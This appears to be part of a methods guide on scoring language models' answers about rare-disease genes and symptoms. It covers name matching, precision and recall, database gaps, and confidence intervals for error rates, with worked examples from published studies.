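Jiang and colleagues tested their matching program on disease synonyms it had not seen. It linked only 39.6% of the synonyms for ultra-rare diseases to the right OMIM entry, compared with 49.9% for less rare ones. A program like this marks some correct answers wrong, more often for the rarest diseases. To see whether this could explain the low scores, they assumed that the program had recognised only 39.6% of the models' correct answers for ultra-rare diseases. That raised the best small model's score on these diseases from 4.6% to 11.6% (4.6 ÷ 0.396). This was still less than half the 25.6% scored by a conventional program that compares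 symptoms with curated disease profiles.

Looser matching causes the opposite error. When Jiang and colleagues ignored word order and words such as "syndrome" and "type", one simplified name covered 108 unrelated disorders of brain development. An answer naming any of them would have matched all the others, so the team discarded every simplified name that belonged to more than one entry.

Genes are easier to match because each has one approved symbol and a permanent HGNC identifier. Even so, a tester should read a random sample of both the matches and the mismatches before trusting the totals.

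### Scoring an answer

Once the names match, a tester can calculate precision (here, the share of the answer's genes that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's genes that are in the answer). Two other common measures give a single figure for each answer:

- The Jaccard index is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either.
- Exact match is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise.

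Suppose a model is asked which gene causes Currarino syndrome and answers MNX1, HOXC13 and CURS. The reference lists only MNX1, so the answer is complete but includes two false links.

| Genes in the reference | Genes in the answer | Recall | Precision | Jaccard | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNX1 | MNX1, HOXC13, CURS | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| APP, PSEN1, PSEN2 | PSEN1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
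| APP, PSEN1, PSEN2 | APP, PSEN1, PSEN2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNX1 | "I don't know" | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

The first two answers have the same Jaccard index, although one contains invented links and the other leaves links out. Precision and recall show the difference, so a test should report both. It should also report separately the share of questions the model declined to answer, because precision is undefined when an answer contains no genes.

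A test that counts only recall, as GeneTuring's gene-disease module does, does not penalise invented links and would give the Currarino answer full marks. *A Systematic Review of Genes Affecting Endocochlear Potential* gives a real example of the errors such a score leaves out. The reviewers asked ChatGPT for genes reported to reduce a voltage in the inner ear that hearing depends on. Of the 43 genes it listed, 17 were right and 26 were wrong. One of the 17 was new to the reviewers, so the list had some value, but its precision was only 40%.

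*PathGeneLink* (2026) applies the same measures to a whole set of links between genes and tissue features that doctors see under a microscope. Its system proposed 110 links in the test, and clinicians had judged 85 of them valid, for a precision of 85 ÷ 110, or 0.77. The clinicians had accepted 102 links in all, so recall was 85 ÷ 102, or 0.83. A language model without the system's evidence had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.42 on the same pairs.

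An evaluator can combine scores from many answers by averaging each answer's precision or by pooling all the links. If one answer contains a single correct link and another contains nine false ones, the average precision per answer is 50%, but only 10% of the pooled links are correct. Pooling gives a better estimate of how often a link is wrong, while averaging gives a better estimate of how a typical question turns out.

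Long answers contain many statements besides gene-disease links. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to score every statement in an answer in *DAHL*. They generated 8,573 questions from biomedical papers and had GPT-4o split each model's answers into single claims. A second model, connected to web search, marked each claim true or false. The score was the average share of true claims per answer, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.9365.

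The method scales well but has weaknesses. On 99 answers that people also scored, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55, so the automatic score accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the human one. The checker tended to reject claims whose meaning depended on the previous sentence. Seo and colleagues also excluded replies such as "I don't know", so a model that declined every hard question could still get an excellent score. All claims count equally, so an answer with nine true background statements and one false gene-disease link would score 0.9, which is why medical genetics needs a separate score for the links.

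### Six models and 10,892 rare diseases

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) gave six general models the name and synonyms of each of Orphanet's 10,892 diseases and asked open questions about its main symptoms and causal genes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four with downloadable weights (Llama 3.3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Phi-4). The researchers converted the gene names to HGNC identifiers by hand and compared them with the genes in OMIM and Orphanet.

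Claude 3.7 had a median recall of 0.64 and GPT-4o 0.61. The four downloadable models had medians between 0.35 and 0.50, and the larger ones generally did better. Most of these diseases have one causal gene, so recall for each of them can only be 0 or 1. The medians are therefore safer to read as rough overall rates than as the result for a typical disease.

Precision was lower than recall for all six models because each added genes that neither database linked to the disease. Huang and colleagues found that precision was nearly always higher than recall on multiple-choice questions about related proteins, gene synonyms and the tissues where a gene is active. The tasks differ, but the format probably explains much of the contrast, because a model can add any gene when answering an open question but can choose only from the listed options in a multiple-choice one.

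The diseases that Groza and colleagues chose also made false links more likely. Orphanet lists no causal gene for 4,037 of the 10,892 diseases, and for many of those the best answer would have been that no gene is known.

The models did much worse on symptoms. The median Jaccard index was below 0.10 for most comparisons with the databases, and only slightly higher when the researchers counted only symptoms that Orphanet lists as frequent. Some mismatches were answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "intellectual disability" in place of a more specific term. The two commercial models scored about 0.55 on a similarity measure that gives credit for related terms. Gene answers cannot receive this kind of credit because one gene is not a broader version of another.

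The similarity scores for symptoms were no lower for rarer diseases, whereas Jiang and colleagues found a steep drop. This may be because Groza and colleagues told the models which disease to describe, while Jiang and colleagues asked them to identify the disease from its symptoms. A model may describe a rare disease tolerably well when given its name but still fail to suggest it as a diagnosis.

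GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are now old, and apparently no one has published a repeat of this test with newer models. The closest substitute is the five-option results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but that format is easier. Newer models also did very well on the examination questions in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* reports that several newer models, including Grok-4 and GPT-5, extract gene-disease links from a paper they are given with more than 90% accuracy. These results suggest that a repeat would produce better figures, but they don't show how much better, especially for precision.

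### Are unlisted links errors or leads?

Groza and colleagues argue that a link's absence from the databases is not enough to call it false. Research on rare diseases is sparse, curators need time to catch up, and some real associations appear only in case reports.

The researchers identified 1,300 symptoms that GPT-4o and Claude had named in parts of the body that Orphanet's record of the disease did not cover. They expected these symptoms to be especially likely to be false, and reviewed 130 of them by hand. Published case reports supported 42.3% of the 130, and another 27.0% were already in OMIM. Only 30.7% were invalid, and some of those were indirect effects of the disease.

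They propose that databases store such suggestions in a separate, clearly marked category, starting with those that two commercial models make independently. When they added the symptoms that both models had suggested to the data a conventional diagnostic program uses, the program's results improved slightly.

It is reasonable to give curators unlisted links to check, but it would be unwise to rely on a link before someone has checked it. The 130 reviewed items were symptoms, and gene-disease links may have much weaker support. When Groza and colleagues searched PubMed abstracts for evidence of the models' unlisted genes, the median share with support was zero for every model. Full papers may contain evidence that the abstracts omit, but probably not for most of the links.

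Groza and colleagues also accept that many of the suggestions that the models shared are probably shared errors.

Their examples of supported genes include FOXG1, for an atypical form of Rett syndrome. GPT-4 often named this same gene wrongly in the study by Kim and colleagues. A model that names FOXG1 so readily will sometimes be right, and the published evidence shows when. Until someone has found that evidence, the verdict on a lead is "not found", as for any other unlisted link.

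### Correcting for an incomplete database

Records missing from the database can distort a model's error rate, so people should review the mismatches. Suppose a model gives 1,000 gene-disease links and the database lacks 100 of them. Counting all 100 as errors gives an error rate of 10%. If reviewers find good evidence for 40 of them, the estimated rate falls to 6%.

That estimate assumes that all 900 matched links are right. Some may not be, because the database is out of date or the software matched the wrong disease. The full calculation is:

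error rate = (unmatched links without support + matched links that are wrong) ÷ all links

Reviewing the mismatches alone can only lower the measured error rate, so the review should also include a random sample of the matches. If that sample suggested that 2% of the matched links were wrong, that would add 18 errors, and the rate would be (60 + 18) ÷ 1,000, or 7.8%.

The correction can be large. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (May 2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for features of multiple sclerosis in doctors' notes. The model listed 83 features that were missing from the human-prepared reference, and a second review found 45 of them likely to be valid. More than half of the apparent false positives were therefore probably gaps in the reference.

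Gene databases have gaps too. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery*, from March 2026, describes a system that used language models to extract gene-disease links from PubMed abstracts. The system recovered 95.7% of the links that GenCC grades as definitive and found 1,961 links with high penetrance that GenCC lacks. Some of these may be extraction errors, but probably not all of them are. A test that used GenCC alone would count the real ones as errors if a model named them.

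Reviewers should agree beforehand on what counts as support. A single case report may be enough for "has been linked to" but not for "causes". Reviewers should not know which model gave an answer or whether the database contained the link, since either could influence their judgement. Publishing the error rates from before and after review (10% and 6% in the example) shows readers how much the result depends on the reviewers.

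### How precise the error rate is

Suppose a tester checks 200 claims and finds 12 errors, a rate of 6%. Another 200 claims would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% interval gives a range for this uncertainty, using a method that should capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. Here the range is about 3.5% to 10.2%, so the true rate could easily be 1.5 times the measured rate.

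This range comes from the Wilson method, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend for small samples:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured error rate (0.06), n is the number of claims (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.7% to 9.3%, which makes the model look slightly better.

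The choice of formula matters most when a small test finds no errors. For 50 claims without an error, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model is never wrong. The Wilson interval goes up to 7.1%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual methods tend to understate uncertainty badly when a language-model test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

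A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. With 60 errors in 1,000 claims, the error rate is still 6% and the interval runs from 4.7% to 7.6%. Checking five times as many claims reduces the interval's width by a little more than half.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the claims come in clusters. When a model confuses one gene with another, it may get the location, the protein and the inheritance pattern wrong in the same answer. A standard adjustment reduces the sample to an effective size:

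effective size = claims ÷ (1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation)

If the 200 claims came from 40 answers with five claims each, and the correlation between errors in the same answer was 0.2, the claims would give only as much information as about 111 independent claims. The interval for a 6% error rate would then be about 2.9% to 12.1%. Asking about more diseases is usually better than checking more claims about the same ones.

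Two models are easiest to compare on identical questions, because the tester can look at just those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 answered the same 306 five-option gene-disease questions without access to the database. The paired comparison gave a p-value of 0.0076, which is good evidence that Opus 4.8 was more accurate on this kind of question under those conditions, even though the intervals for the two models' accuracy overlapped (75.9% to 84.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.0% to 79.7% for GPT-5.5).
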